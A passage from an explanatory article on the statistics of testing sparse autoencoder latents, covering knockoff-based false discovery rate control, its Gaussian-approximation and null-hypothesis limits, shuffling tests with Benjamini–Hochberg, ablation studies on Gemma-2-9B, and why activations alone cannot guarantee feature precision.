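The numerator of this fraction works like the decoy count. If a latent has nothing to add about sentiment, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of clear losses estimates how many of the clear wins were luck. The threshold was 0.158 and selected 129 latents, so at most 11 latents can have lost by at least that margin.

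The title asks which features are real, but the test answers a narrower question. Its null hypothesis is that a latent adds no information about the label once the other latents are known:

$$z_j \perp y \mid z_{-j},$$

where $z_j$ is the latent's activation, $y$ is the label and $z_{-j}$ stands for the other latents in the test. A perfect latent for French would satisfy this null hypothesis if French has nothing to do with sentiment. So might two near-copies of a real sentiment latent, since each adds almost nothing to the other. A false latent that mixes "praise" with "punctuation" could violate it and be correctly selected. An FDR of 10% for this null hypothesis therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the selected latents match true features.

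### The Gaussian approximation and the other 383 latents

The guarantee holds only if the knockoffs have the right distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution with the latents' estimated means and covariances, but SAE latents are far from Gaussian. Latent 26371, which had the third-highest score, fired on about 5% of inputs and was zero on the rest. Its Gaussian knockoff would almost never be exactly zero and would often be negative. The classifier may treat the two differently even when neither adds information, and wins and losses would then not be equally likely. The true FDR could be above or below 10%.

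*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) presents a method that needs only the expected value of each variable given the others, with and without the outcome, instead of the full distribution. The FDR guarantee is exact if these expected values are known. In practice researchers have to estimate them, and for that case the paper gives supporting theory and experiments but no equally strong guarantee. The null hypothesis is still about a named outcome.

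Enkhbayar also concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because FDR control limits the errors among the 129 selected latents, not the number of relevant latents the test misses. Of the 383 unselected latents, 203 also scored higher than their knockoffs, and at most 180 scored lower. That difference could be due to chance or to a few dozen weak but real associations. A latent with no connection to sentiment may also represent something else. The test also excludes the 32,256 latents that the activity filter removed.

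Tests that control false discoveries can miss many real patterns. Repantis and colleagues planted one real pattern in simulated audits with 115 to 160 questions. When the pattern raised the error rate by 15 percentage points, JANUS confirmed it in less than 10% of runs.

The paper also goes too far in suggesting researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 are false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average false share over many repetitions of the study, so the share in any one list could be 3% or 20%, even with perfect knockoffs.

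### Later work on error control

Shuffling avoids the Gaussian approximation. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) tests 10,240 SAE latents from a model trained on protein sequences against known properties of each position in a protein. At a 5% significance level, 512 latents would appear to match a property by chance even if none did. To find out what chance produces, the researchers shuffled the positions at which a latent was active within each protein, keeping their number the same. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$ results, where $k$ is the largest rank with

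$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and $q$ is the target FDR.

The researchers had trained a model to produce the scores they tested for one of the properties. On one layer, they also ran a stricter test that retrained that model for every shuffle, and the number of significant latents fell by only about 0.3%. This is good evidence that the latents are associated with the properties. But the test examines each latent separately, so a latent can pass because it tends to fire alongside another that tracks the property more directly.

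Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, asked whether latents selected in this way also affect the model's output. For one prompt, "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave the completion "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A method that included the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure had selected 39 latents for the task. Switching off the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, but their overall results are consistent with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, a linear probe fitted to the activations was right only 17% to 35% of the time about whether switching off a latent would raise or lower the output. Predictions from the model's gradients were right 91% to 97% of the time.

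Guo and colleagues also proved that better statistics on the same activations wouldn't solve the problem in general. Ordinary prompts vary the activations only in certain directions. Two networks could respond identically to all those prompts but react in opposite ways to an edit in another direction. Controlling the FDR for associations therefore gives no guarantee about what happens when a researcher edits the latents.

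Researchers could switch off each latent on many prompts, calculate a p-value for its average effect on the output, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This would limit the expected share of selected latents that have no effect. But removing a random direction can also change the output, so a latent with a real effect may still match no feature.

### Which guarantees are possible

A researcher can guarantee an average error rate, but only for a named label and a particular kind of text. For example, if she asks which latents are associated with positive sentiment in film reviews, and her shuffles or knockoffs are valid, she can keep the expected share of false positives among the latents she selects below 10%.

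In a closed synthetic world, a researcher can report precision exactly instead of estimating an error rate. If the data also meet the conditions of a recovery theorem, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, she knows before training that the algorithm will find every feature.

The main obstacle to measuring precision in a trained model is the lack of a reliable way to check whether a single latent is real. With such a check, researchers could estimate precision without the full feature list by testing a random sample of latents. If 90 out of 100 were real, a 95% confidence interval for the precision of the whole dictionary would run from about 82% to 95%. Description scores and editing experiments can't serve as this check because false latents can pass both.

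No statistical method can guarantee precision from a model's activations alone, because different feature lists can produce the same activations. For example, a test that guaranteed 90% precision for either of the two dictionaries for animals and dogs would be wrong if the other were the true list, no matter how much data it used.

A researcher has to add a premise to rule out one of the two lists. She could assume that a model's true features vary independently in strength, or define a true feature as one that later layers read separately. Such a premise might make a guarantee possible, but only for models that satisfy it.
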